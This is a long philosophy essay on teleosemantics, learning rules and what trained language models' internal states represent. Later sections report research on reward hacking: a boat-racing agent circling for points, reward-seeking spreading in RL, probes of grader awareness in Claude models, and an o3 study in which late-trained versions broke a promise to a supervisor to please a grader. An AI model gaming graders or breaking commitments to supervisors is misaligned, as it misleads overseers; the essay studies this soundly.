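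Müller had argued that nothing can succeed or fail without goals. Okasha's condition suggests how a goal could arise in a lineage without anyone setting it, because the condition depends only on whether selection has pushed an organism's traits in the same direction. Meeting the condition justifies treating the organism as if it had a goal, but doesn't imply that the organism wants anything. Both plants and birds can meet it.

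### The organized consumer

The arguments so far are about whether selection can supply functions. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, grants that it can, and agrees that natural selection involves no representation. Wu asks instead how any physical system first came to have representations. Teleosemantics counts a state as a representation only if another part of the system, its consumer, uses it to guide behavior. According to Wu, the theory can therefore explain what a state means once it has a consumer, but not how a lineage came to have consumers. Using it to explain that would be like citing genetic replication to explain the first replicator.

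Wu makes similar objections to four other approaches, including the idea that thinking is computation in an inner language. Wu expects any explanation of the organization these theories presuppose to presuppose further organization of the same kind, and so on. An adequate theory would have to describe the system before the change without assuming that it already represents anything, and make the change intelligible.

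Wu doesn't consider whether producers and consumers could have evolved together. Imagine a single-celled swimmer with a pigment in its membrane. When light hits the pigment, a few ions leak into the cell, and ions happen to slow its tail. The pigment is a waste product, and the tail slows in cold water too. These cells stay a little longer in bright water, where the algae they eat grow best. Cells that leak more in the light, or whose tails respond more strongly to the ions, spend more time near food and divide more often. After many generations, the leak is large and the tail is very sensitive to it, and selection has favored each change partly because of the other.

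At the beginning, the tail uses neither the leak nor the cold as a sign of food. By the end, the leak's function is to slow the tail where there is food. On Millikan's theory, the leak is then a false sign of food when a lamp shines on empty water. There need not be a first generation in which the leak became a representation, but every step involves only chemistry, inheritance and differences in numbers of offspring. The signaling models show the same thing in equations, since they start with senders and receivers whose habits match only by chance. This process seems to meet both of Wu's conditions.

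Wu replies to accounts of this kind that a physical description still doesn't explain why a state counts as a representation. To explain that, we need the notion of a state's being used as a representation, but only to classify the result. Similarly, we need the concept of marriage to explain why two people count as married, but they don't have to have been married before the wedding.

The swimmer answers Wu's full demand less completely. Wu asks about states whose failures register within the system itself, not just in an observer's judgment. A swimmer that stops under the lamp only goes hungry. The example could include cells whose leak weakens after a long stay without food, so that a failure changes how the cell behaves later. Such cells might evolve in the same gradual way, but it is less clear how far this could go. Wu first describes the states as ones that support inference and can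 combine into new thoughts, but later treats these abilities as typical signs rather than requirements. If they are requirements, the swimmer falls far short of them, and nobody has described the steps from its leak to a thought about a triangle.

### Three claims about purpose

None of these critics believes that evolution needs someone or something to intend its results, though the claim that evolutionary explanation depends on purpose could be read that way. Fodor mentions such an agent only to reject it. The animal with the conspicuous color dies for a definite reason, although nobody intended anything.

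It could instead mean that functions depend on norms, which make some things good and others bad, and that causes and numbers of offspring can't account for these norms. Searle traces them to observers and Nagel to the laws of nature. The philosopher Mark Bedau made a better case for them in 1991 with an example about clay. Clay crystals grow, break apart and seed new crystals with the same flaws. Suppose one flaw makes a crystal sticky, and sticky clay dams streams. The pools dry out, and the wind carries the dust to other streams, where it seeds more sticky clay. Stickiness is then common because it helps the clay spread. Yet it sounds absurd to say that the clay is sticky in order to spread, because nothing is good or bad for clay. Bedau concluded that purpose involves value as well as selection.

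The remaining possibility is that purposes play no part in the process and functions are only its result. Teleosemantics depends on this claim, and none of the arguments above refutes it, but Bedau's example shows how little it establishes. If a history of selection is enough for a function, the clay's stickiness has one too. A defender can accept that, since the clay has no state that guides its behavior and so nothing that could be in error. But the swimmer under the lamp is then wrong only in the sense that its situation lacks the food that made slowing down worthwhile for its ancestors. Anyone who thinks an error must also be bad for the creature that makes it must also appeal to values, as Bedau does.

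## Which learning rules can give a state a function

The swimmer's leak acquired its function over many generations. Taddeo and Floridi's robots evolve too, but each one also has to settle on its own symbols during its life, using Hebb's rule. Learning can take the place of natural selection in a theory of content only if it does two things that selection did for the swimmer. It must keep a state or connection because of something it does, and leave a difference between getting things right and getting them wrong. Learning rules differ a good deal on both points.

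### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

A hypothetical robot has a light sensor, a microphone and one unit that receives signals from both. Each sensor reads +1 when its input is above the usual level and −1 when it is below. The unit's output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the light and sound readings, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of their connections to the unit. The lamp in the robot's room hums, so the two readings agree three-quarters of the time.

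Hebb's rule changes each weight by η times the input times the output. The product of a reading with itself is always 1, and the product of the two readings averages ¾ − ¼ = ½. The average changes are therefore

Δw₁ = η(w₁ + ½w₂) and Δw₂ = η(½w₁ + w₂).

Larger weights produce a larger output, and a larger output produces larger increases in the weights. This growth never stops, which no brain or circuit could sustain. In 1982 the computer scientist Erkki Oja added a brake:

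Δwᵢ = η(xᵢy − y²wᵢ).

The subtracted term increases with the square of the output, and the weights settle where w₁² + w₂² = 1. The table shows the average course of both rules when η is 0.1 and only the light connection starts with any strength.

| Rounds | Hebb's rule: light, sound | Oja's rule: light, sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 10 | 2.84, 1.21 | 0.91, 0.43 |
| 50 | 548, 536 | 0.71, 0.70 |

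Under both rules the two weights become nearly equal, so the unit responds to whatever makes light and sound rise and fall together. Oja's rule finds the combination of inputs that varies most, so if the builder doubled the light sensor's readings to +2 and −2, the weights would settle at about 0.96 and 0.29, although light would matter no more to the robot than before.

In a weak sense, the rule keeps the microphone's connection because of what the connection does. The connection grows because its signals tend to arrive when the unit is active, and those signals help to make the unit active. But this effect stays inside the circuit and doesn't amount to success. If a ceiling fan produces the hum on some days, the unit responds and the connection grows as before, and nothing that happens to the robot counts as a mistake.

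Dretske's notion of indication had the same gap. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things that are on the right, yet the wearer's visual states carry as much information about location as anyone else's. Oja's unit shares this problem with indication, and both have a second one, because correlation doesn't pick out a single content. A cell that responds to edges, for example, correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and bits of texture.

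### Use without success

Taddeo and Floridi intend Hebb's rule to strengthen the pairings of symbol and state that a robot uses most, so that the robot settles on one symbol for each state. They don't use the rule to find patterns in sensor readings.

An urn example, which is not their model, illustrates why this might not happen. The urn starts with one ball marked K and one marked M. At each left turn, the robot draws a ball, uses that symbol, and returns the ball with another of the same kind. Each use of a symbol therefore makes the robot more likely to use it again.

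After two turns, the robot has used K twice with probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, M twice with the same probability, and each symbol once with the remaining ⅓. The possible totals for K remain equally likely after more turns. After ten turns, there are eleven of them, from zero to ten. In the long run, K's share of the uses settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In nine runs out of ten, neither symbol ends up with more than 95 percent of the uses. A robot that has used K six times and M four times has a 7 in 12 chance of using K next, and K's final share will also be 7/12 on average.

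If the chance of drawing a symbol were instead proportional to the square of its number of balls, the same robot would use K next with probability 49/74, or about 66 percent, and would eventually use only one of the two symbols. So repetition can produce the habit Taddeo and Floridi want if it strengthens a pairing steeply enough.

But it would still only be a habit, because a stray M after K has taken over is unusual but nothing in the rule makes it wrong. The signaling urns of Argiento and colleagues work almost the same way, except that players add a ball only when the receiver's act was right. With two equally likely states, that condition is enough to bring the players to near-perfect communication.

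### Adding a reward

A small change to Hebb's rule has a similar effect:

Δw = η · r · x · y,

where r is a reward that is positive when things go well and negative when they go badly. Neuroscientists often assign a role like that of r to dopamine in animal brains.

Suppose light and sound are now independent, each is on half the time, and the robot stops at random half the time. The robot has a solar panel, and it gains a unit of energy when it stops in the light, loses a unit when it stops in the dark, and neither gains nor loses when it moves on. Let x be 1 when an input is on and y be 1 when the robot stops, with both 0 otherwise. Light and sound each coincide with stopping a quarter of the time, so Hebb's rule strengthens both connections by η/4 per moment on average. With the reward included, the light connection still gains η/4, because every stop in the light has a reward of +1. The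 sound connection doesn't change on average, because half of the stops during a sound happen in the dark and the gains and losses cancel out.

The light connection now grows because it stops the robot where there is energy. Dretske's rat came to connect the light in its cage with the lever in the same way. Error is also possible, because the robot might stop under a lamp whose light its panel can't use.

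In both cases something has to supply r. Rats will learn to press a lever for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. This is a mistake by the standard of natural selection, though not by that of the rat's reward system, because sweetness became rewarding in the rat's ancestors when it came with sugar. An animal's reward signal can therefore itself be mistaken. The robot's r measures whatever the builder connected it to. If the builder had connected it to the microphone, the robot would learn to stop wherever there was a hum, and it might run its battery flat without failing by the standard of its learning rule.

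### Selection inside a brain

Some philosophers think this sort of learning is literally a form of selection. According to Justin Garson's generalized selected-effects theory (2017), a trait's function is the effect that helped traits of its type reproduce, or merely persist, better than others in the same population. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, are the standard example of things that persist without reproducing. In a newborn mammal, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fiber, and the connections compete until only one remains. If that connection survived because of something it did, its function is to do that.

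But differential persistence is very common. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet few people would say that the function of a rock's hardness is to resist the waves. Garson excludes the rocks because they don't form a population in the required sense. One rock's survival doesn't affect another's, whereas one synapse's success can eliminate its neighbor.

Requiring competition has odd results for learning rules. In the reward example, the two connections don't compete, since the light connection would have grown just as fast if the robot had had no microphone. Under Oja's rule they do compete, because the squares of their weights must add up to 1, but their growth doesn't depend on success as it does under the reward rule. An engineer could combine the two rules, but it is hard to see why this would matter for meaning, since the light connection would grow for the same reason either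 way. Requiring competition may be a good way to avoid assigning functions to beaches, but a theory of content needs the link to success more.

Garson and Papineau argued in 2019 that selection among neural connections can solve an old problem for teleosemantics, which is how people can represent things their ancestors never encountered. Natural selection can't have favored a state for tracking levers or telephones, but conditioning during a person's lifetime can favor connections that respond to them. They developed this idea in most detail for perception and sketched how it might extend to concepts. The extension is harder because people can form new desires after reading a single sentence, and a desire such as wanting to bury an iPhone under a magnolia doesn't come from a series of rewarded trials.

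Shea's 2018 theory doesn't require a population. Shea calls an outcome a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if producing it in the past helped to make the system behave this way. A robot that reaches its charger from many starting points and around various obstacles satisfies the first condition. It satisfies the second if earlier arrivals strengthened the connections that produce this behavior. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) lists the three processes that can satisfy the second condition on Shea's view: natural selection, a system's contribution to its own persistence, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behavior.

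Reward learning qualifies, but plain Hebbian learning doesn't, because the changes it makes to connections don't depend on outcomes. Shea's theory also handles the rocks more naturally than Garson's, since a rock doesn't reach any outcome by varied means.

### Gradient descent

Large neural networks mostly learn by gradient descent, which makes error explicit. A loss function assigns a number to how bad the network's output is, and each weight changes in the direction that reduces this number. Suppose a network with one weight tries to match a target t with the output wx, and the loss is ½(t − wx)². The rule is then

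Δw = η(t − wx)x.

This is Hebb's rule with the output replaced by its shortfall from the target. If x is 1, t is 2, w is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the shortfall is 1.5 and w rises by 0.15. With each repetition w rises by less, and it approaches 2. The rule doesn't need a separate term to limit the weight, as Oja's does, because the changes shrink as the output approaches the target.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that such training is a kind of artificial selection, and that weights acquire functions from their role in reducing the loss. One important difference they consider is that mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, while gradient descent changes each weight in a direction calculated to reduce the loss. They think this doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal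 pursuit of it. That reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that natural selection creates goals.

A better reason is that blind trials could provide the same guidance. Suppose a programmer tries weights of 0.51 and 0.49 in the example, gets losses of 1.11 and 1.14, and keeps 0.51 because its loss is lower. The slope between the two losses is 0.03 divided by 0.02, or 1.5, which is exactly the shortfall that gradient descent uses. Calculus is vastly faster than trial and error for a network with billions of weights, but with either method the weight changes because the change lowers the loss.

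Their histories still differ, because natural selection depends on what variants actually did, while gradient descent depends on what a slightly different weight would do. But the new weight then helps produce actual outputs, and later training pushes it back if it drifts to where the loss is higher. This resembles the selection that keeps wings working, and Wright's formula fits it well enough, in that the weight has its value because that value keeps the loss low.

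The direction of adjustment also explains how a network's state can be about the weather without the weather being about the network, even though the correlation between them is symmetric. Training adjusts the network to fit the data and leaves the data unchanged. This asymmetry isn't enough to give the state content, though, because Oja's rule also adjusts a unit to fit its inputs but provides no standard of error.

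### One network or many variants

A single network doesn't reproduce, and ordinary training doesn't keep other networks to compare it with. If functions require selection within a population, it is unclear what the population could be.

In reinforcement learning, the obvious candidates are the network's own attempts. Suppose a language model writes eight answers to the same problem. Two work through the steps and score 1, while six guess and score ½, so the average is 0.625. A common method raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average, which is +0.375 for a careful answer and −0.125 for a guess. The replicator dynamics for signaling monkeys used the same difference, Wᵢ − W̄. With shares of ¼ and ¾, that equation would increase the share of careful answers at a rate of ¼ × 0.375, or about 0.094, and reduce the share of guesses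 at the same rate.

*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) connects learning to selection in whole populations of learners. It derives a term like the one in the replicator equation from how individual agents learn, without assuming a fitness function. The resulting fitness can depend on how the agents learn.

*Physics of RL* applies similar mathematics inside a single model. In its simplified setting, every answer either involves reasoning about what will earn a reward or solves the task directly. Reward-seeking can spread if it scores better from the start, or if the model becomes good at it fast enough to catch up. Improvement in one training environment also carries over to similar ones, and a general strategy such as reward-seeking can gain from all of them. If reward-seeking has an initial advantage and enough improvement carries over, adding environments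 can make it dominate even if it was very rare at first. The analysis relies on unrealistic assumptions, such as that practice at one approach doesn't improve the other.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They verified it on several training setups. They aim to find the pressures that make unwanted traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

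These are real selection processes, in which traits spread because of their effects on reward. But a trait doesn't necessarily have a function just because it is common after training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, focusing on where the model starts. As in the urn, a behavior might prevail partly because it had an early lead. It has a function only to the extent that its effects explain why it prevailed.

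Next-word prediction, the first stage in training a language model, is a harder case, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word instead of trying out rival answers. The loss depends on the probability assigned to the actual next word. Any competition must be between parts of the network. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a proposal of this kind, in which a cognitive pattern is a computation that influences what an AI does, such as one that triggers a grabbing movement when trash comes into view, and patterns gain or lose influence through selection.

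Such patterns probably do not meet Garson's requirement. The same weights can belong to many patterns, so there may be no definite fact about how many patterns a network contains or which ones compete. Shea's account avoids this difficulty because next-word training is learning from feedback whether or not anything inside the network competes. His account therefore seems the better basis for attributing functions to networks trained this way.

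Neither account solves the old problem of properties that always occur together. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Suppose a state S makes the agent run, and someone then moves the coin to the middle. On a theory like Millikan's, S led to reward only because there was a coin at the end, so S is now false. On a theory like Neander's, S can't have the function of responding to coins, because the agent never became sensitive to them. The same dispute arises over the frog, but here experimenters know exactly what earned the reward and still have to choose between the theories.

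### Objectives that a designer chose

Whoever writes the loss function decides what counts as an error. In Williams's example, Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people still write "Warsaw" because the news has barely spread. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" is right if its task is to predict what people write, and wrong if its task is to name the capital.

Williams argues that training history can settle which task it is. Next-word training reinforces probable continuations, so a probable falsehood would not count against the model. Later training often uses human ratings, which can favor answers for being true. The two stages may therefore create different standards within one model. If recent history matters most, as some versions of the selected-effect theory hold, the standard set by the ratings should apply, but only where the ratings influenced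 the relevant behavior. For example, if raters never asked about capitals, the next-word standard would still apply to the model's answers about Warsaw.

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that training a model to predict the next word can give its internal states functions that concern more than words. Tracking physical facts would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook, so training could select for internal states that track those facts. Whether this happens in language models depends on what their internal states track and do.

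A critic can say that all such functions come from the designer's purposes. Dennett's coin device detected quarters in one country and quarter-balboas in another because its owners wanted different things from it. Engineers likewise choose a loss to get what they want. If the functions depend on what the engineers want, any content based on those functions does too, and is therefore derived.

A boat-racing game suggests that the reward used in training, not the designers' wishes, determines the functions of an agent's internal states. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the reward came from hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in one place and hit the same targets whenever they reappeared. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the boat as an example of a system that gets a high reward in an unintended way without having any concept of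 reward. If the designers' wishes determined the functions of the agent's internal states, those states would be failing whenever the boat circled. But they exist in their present form because circling scored points, so by the standard that shaped them they are working properly.

Shea's theory also counts an outcome as a task function if someone designed the system to produce it. The boat might then have two standards, finishing the race and hitting targets, and meet one while failing the other. But a designer's intention already has content, so only functions that come from feedback can help explain how content first arises.

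Unlike the coin device's function, these functions also don't change when the designers change their minds. If the boat's designers later decided that they liked circling, or forgot about the project, the same outcomes would still have shaped the boat's behavior. This is closer to dog breeding, where a breeder who keeps the dogs that find the most truffles sets the standard but need not know that the dogs have any internal state that responds to truffles. It would be strange to conclude that a dog smells truffles only in the sense that "%" means percent.

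A designer's choice of loss doesn't by itself make the resulting content derived, since derived content depends on an interpretation or intention, while these functions depend on a history that the designer only helped cause. This is still a concession to the critics, because it leaves the first standard unexplained. Taddeo and Floridi wanted symbols to acquire meaning without goals from outside, and a loss function is clearly an outside goal.

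The loss function determines how much meaning people supply when they set a system's goal. If a network learns to sort photographs that people have labeled "cat" and "dog", the labels come from people who already understand the words, which the Z condition forbids. If a robot learns to predict its own next sensor reading, an engineer still writes the formula that compares the prediction with the reading, but the correct answer comes from the robot's surroundings. No one has to know what the robot's states stand for, and a false prediction increases the loss by a definite amount. The Z condition, as written, seems to allow this. But this standard doesn't measure how well the robot fares, so a robot that correctly predicts its own battery failure and does nothing about it has made no error.

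## What the states of trained language models represent, 2021 to 2026

If training gives functions to the states inside a language model, those states may be about something, but it isn't obvious what. Suppose a state leads a model to complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The state could be about text and mean that "Warsaw" usually comes next. It could be about people and mean that they believe Warsaw is the capital. Or it could be about the city itself. Training data rarely separates these possibilities, because most people know the capital of Poland and write accordingly.

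A model that has only ever received text can seem able to represent only text. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this point with a story that Williams retells. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies look sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and has nothing to connect with the signal for one.

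Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. But good answers don't show what the model's states are about, since a model might produce them from patterns in text alone.

### Maps of colors and cities

A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors for color words in three models with a standard measure of how similar colors look. Words for similar colors tended to have similar vectors, though the match was modest. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from models' internal activity using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to that activity to estimate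 some property.

Williams argues that such resemblances prove little by themselves. The distances between points in a frog's neural activity might match the distances between some asteroids by chance. A resemblance to the world could also be a side effect of a resemblance to text. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar sentences because the colors are similar, so a model that captured only how people use the words would mirror the colors too.

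On Williams's account, a resemblance gives a state content only if the system uses it and its accuracy helps to explain the system's success. Some experiments have tested for such use. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that certain models turn a country into its capital by adding a particular vector partway through their processing. When they took this vector from a question about Poland and added it while a model was processing "China", the model moved toward "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37 percent of cases, but it often worked, so later processing seems to respond to the relation between the two vectors.

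Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activity away from the point that matched a city's real coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. This shows that the internal map matters to the model's answers, but not that the map represents the world, because the team never compared this effect with the effect of disrupting the activity's match to patterns in text.

Williams suggests comparing a map of word use with a map of actual capitals. The two would differ because "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a layer of the network to fit one map better, then the other, and see which change improves the model's performance more, judged by the standard that its training set.

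Some researchers look instead for agreement between models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which different models grow more alike as they improve because they all approach the structure of one reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that agreement doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because two models can share a state that means "dog or badly lit horse" as easily as one that means "dog". They also describe a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models produce more chance similarities. When the team controlled for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared and only more local ones remained.

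### The argument for states about the world

In a paper first posted in 2023 and revised before publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a language model's vectors could refer to things in the world without relying on anyone's interpretation. Harnad had proposed solving this problem for symbols by connecting them to sensory images. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this only connects one representation to another and doesn't explain what connects the images to the world.

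Their own answer, like Dretske's, requires a state to carry information about something and to have the function of carrying it. They argue that a text-trained model can meet the first condition indirectly, because people's dealings with the world leave traces in what they write. Even word order can carry information, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", where the verbs follow the order of the events.

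The chain from the world to the model is long, but so are many of the chains that lead to human thoughts. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they acknowledge that a text-only model, unlike any animal, depends entirely on people's contact with the world.

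Another difficulty, raised by Williams, is that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so the appearance of the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. This matters less if the model's state concerns a lasting fact, such as which city is the capital of Poland, because texts about Poland do carry information about its capital.

The second condition is harder to meet. The main argument that it can be met concerns preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare answers to the same question and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the ones they prefer. If the judges care only about accuracy, internal states that help the model give true answers will persist because they carry information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking facts, even if the model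 sometimes invents things.

They argue more cautiously that next-word prediction can have the same result. If a thousand sentences depend on who won a certain match, a model can predict them all from one record of the winner instead of storing a thousand patterns. Training for accurate prediction with limited resources may therefore favor states that track the facts behind the text. They expect this only in limited domains.

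They also suggest that a model can acquire such functions from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In one experiment, researchers gave models several color words with their numerical color codes and asked for the code of a new word. This seems the weakest of the three arguments, because a prompt may lead the model to produce suitable states without any process that keeps a state because it succeeded earlier.

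### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that word prediction can produce such states comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole position.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello from lists of earlier moves, such as "E3, D3". They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. After training on 20 million computer-generated games, its top prediction was illegal about 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. They also trained a second network on data that excluded all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves. It still made almost no illegal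 predictions in games that began with that move, so it hadn't simply memorized games.

The team then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, while probes of an untrained network were wrong about a quarter of the time. To find out whether the network used this information, the team altered its activity so that a probe read a different disc on one square. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors about which moves were now legal, compared with 2.68 for its predictions before the change.

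Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler code in the same network. It records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière recount that changing a square from "yours" to "mine" in the network's activity again changed the network's predictions as the rules require.

This evidence fits the teleosemantic conditions well. The states carry information about the board, the network uses them, and training presumably kept them because they made its predictions more accurate. The states can also be wrong, because the network might record "mine" for a square that holds the opponent's disc.

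In Othello, the rules and the list of moves completely determine the position, and nobody moved a physical disc in the computer-generated games. One could therefore say that the network tracks a complicated property of the list, and that "the board" is only a convenient name for that property. The capital of Poland is different, because a text can be wrong about it. Othello-GPT shows that predicting symbols can produce states about something that no symbol explicitly states, but not that such states can be about anything beyond what the symbols determine.

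### Evidence from full-scale models

Some evidence from 2026 concerns large commercial models and a subject less closely tied to the text, the grading of their attempts during reinforcement learning. The grader is usually automatic. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarizes reports by the AI company Anthropic on its Claude models. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish tasks where cheating was easier from tasks where it was harder, and this distinction grew during training. When researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.

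A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

These findings add to the Othello-GPT result because a task description needn't determine how somebody will grade the answer, whereas a list of moves does determine the position on a board. We would also expect the drop in reward if training had kept the state because it helped the model score well. But the models learned about their tasks through text, so a probe for "easy to cheat" might be picking up a style of task description that happens to go with weak graders. Researchers would have to vary the style and the grader separately to rule this out, much as Williams proposes for capitals.

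### Identical weights with different histories

Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory depends on history, so it has its own version of Swampman, the accidental duplicate of a person. Suppose someone sets a network's weights at random and, by an extraordinary coincidence, gets exactly the weights of a normally trained model. The two networks will respond to every prompt in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained network's states represent nothing, because no training gave them functions. Even a short period of further training could begin to change that.

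They also consider a case of lucky pre-training. One model learns to predict words and then goes through preference tuning. Another only learns to predict words but happens to end up with the same weights. Because the second model has a training history, its states can have whatever content word prediction can give them, but they lack the content that the first model's states get from preference tuning.

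Neither case is likely to occur. An ordinary copy of a model is not a chance duplicate, because its weights were copied from weights that training produced. But if either case did occur, any probe would give the same reading in both models, and the same change to their activity would have the same effect. If content depends on history, studying a network's activity can't reveal its content unless we also know how the network came about.

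### The facts or the raters' beliefs

Critics who accept the theory can still dispute what training selects for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to argue that the states of a model trained only to predict words represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those states toward the beliefs people express in text and ratings. The paper adds that a system may not need states directed at the world to understand it.

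Training on human ratings might favor states that track raters' beliefs over states that track the facts. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false answer. They prefer the true answer in 950 cases, but in the other 50 they share a misconception and prefer the false one. A state that tracked the facts would predict the raters' choice in 950 cases, while one that tracked their beliefs would predict it in all 1,000. Training will therefore favor the second state if the model can learn the difference.

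Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the facts still explain most of the success. Raters who check an atlas believe Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is. The fact leads to the belief, and the belief leads to the reward, so both help explain why the state persists. The frog raises the same problem, since the speck and the food both explain why it has its detector.

In this case, however, the two main theories seem to favor the same answer. On a theory like Millikan's, the state leads to reward only when it matches what the raters believe. On a theory like Neander's, the answer depends on which response is a means to the other. Tracking the facts helps the model match the raters, but matching the raters doesn't help it track the facts when the raters are wrong. The ICML paper's conclusion is therefore more plausible for states that get their functions from ratings alone.

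*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that truths reach a language model only through people, who can easily distort them. But some training doesn't depend on opinion. When a model writes a program, an automatic test can run the program and reward the model if it works. People write the test, but whether the program passes doesn't depend on what they expect. A state that tracks what a program will do could get its function from such results. So some of a model's states may be about the world while others are about people's beliefs.

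In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a language model as a whole represents, in the way a scientific model represents a planet or an economy, and answers that it represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed. This answer is compatible with either view of the internal states, just as a weather program could simulate a storm whatever its individual variables stood for.

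### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training selects internal states but argues that the model's connection to the world comes from people. When a frog's prey detector fails, the animal with the faulty state goes hungry. In preference tuning, by contrast, the raters have experience of the world, while the model receives only a number for each answer. The ratings select for text that satisfies people who know about the world.

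Cojocariu compares a model to a picture. A photograph of a cat preserves the cat's shape and colors, and light from the cat produced it, but Cojocariu denies that it refers to the cat. An artificial image could look the same without coming from any particular cat. The comparison works against theories based on resemblance alone. It is less effective against Coelho Mollo and Millière, who require that a state be selected for the information it carries and that the system use it, since a photograph doesn't use its own colors for anything.

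In another of Cojocariu's examples, people move to Mars and take a language model with them. Life there changes how the settlers use words such as "heavy" and "outside". The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track texts about a world rather than the world itself.

The model's advice would be dangerous, but the example doesn't show that its states lack content. A map of Earth is still about Earth if someone takes it to Mars. A frog in a pond full of pellets also makes the same mistake repeatedly, and defenders of teleosemantics cite such mistakes as evidence that the frog's states have content. Treating the model's mistake differently would require a reason to think that its states never had the function of tracking conditions on Earth.

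Cojocariu distinguishes a frog's fly detector from a language model by what controls their states. A fly controls the detector while it is there, and the detector stops firing when the fly leaves. Fires have no such control over a model's states about fire. This is a real difference, although a person's thoughts about Napoleon aren't under Napoleon's control either. People may be able to think about Napoleon only because other states of theirs are in direct contact with things, and a text-only model has no such states. The standard theories don't settle whether a system needs direct contact with some things before it can represent others indirectly.

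The objection also applies to fewer systems than it once did. Many now combine a language model with web searches, memory and tools, and the Brains Blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière mentions robots that learn from the results of their own actions. A bigger question for such systems is whether the content belongs to the language model, a planning component, or the whole running system. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that attaching a language model to a robot changes nothing unless the robot's successes and failures then shape the model's states.

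Cojocariu's own theory would rule out content for other reasons. On this theory, an organism achieves grounding through experience, before it has any language. If that is right, better training data won't help. But teleosemantics was meant to explain content without assuming experience, so its defenders will want an argument that content requires experience.

### Models that learn to please their grader

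Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows what its grader approves of or what is true or honest when the two differ. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Graders usually reward what developers want, so a model that tries to please its grader will usually behave like one that does what its developers want. The team therefore taught the models that graders and developers wanted different things.

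They did this by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, the documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

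| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

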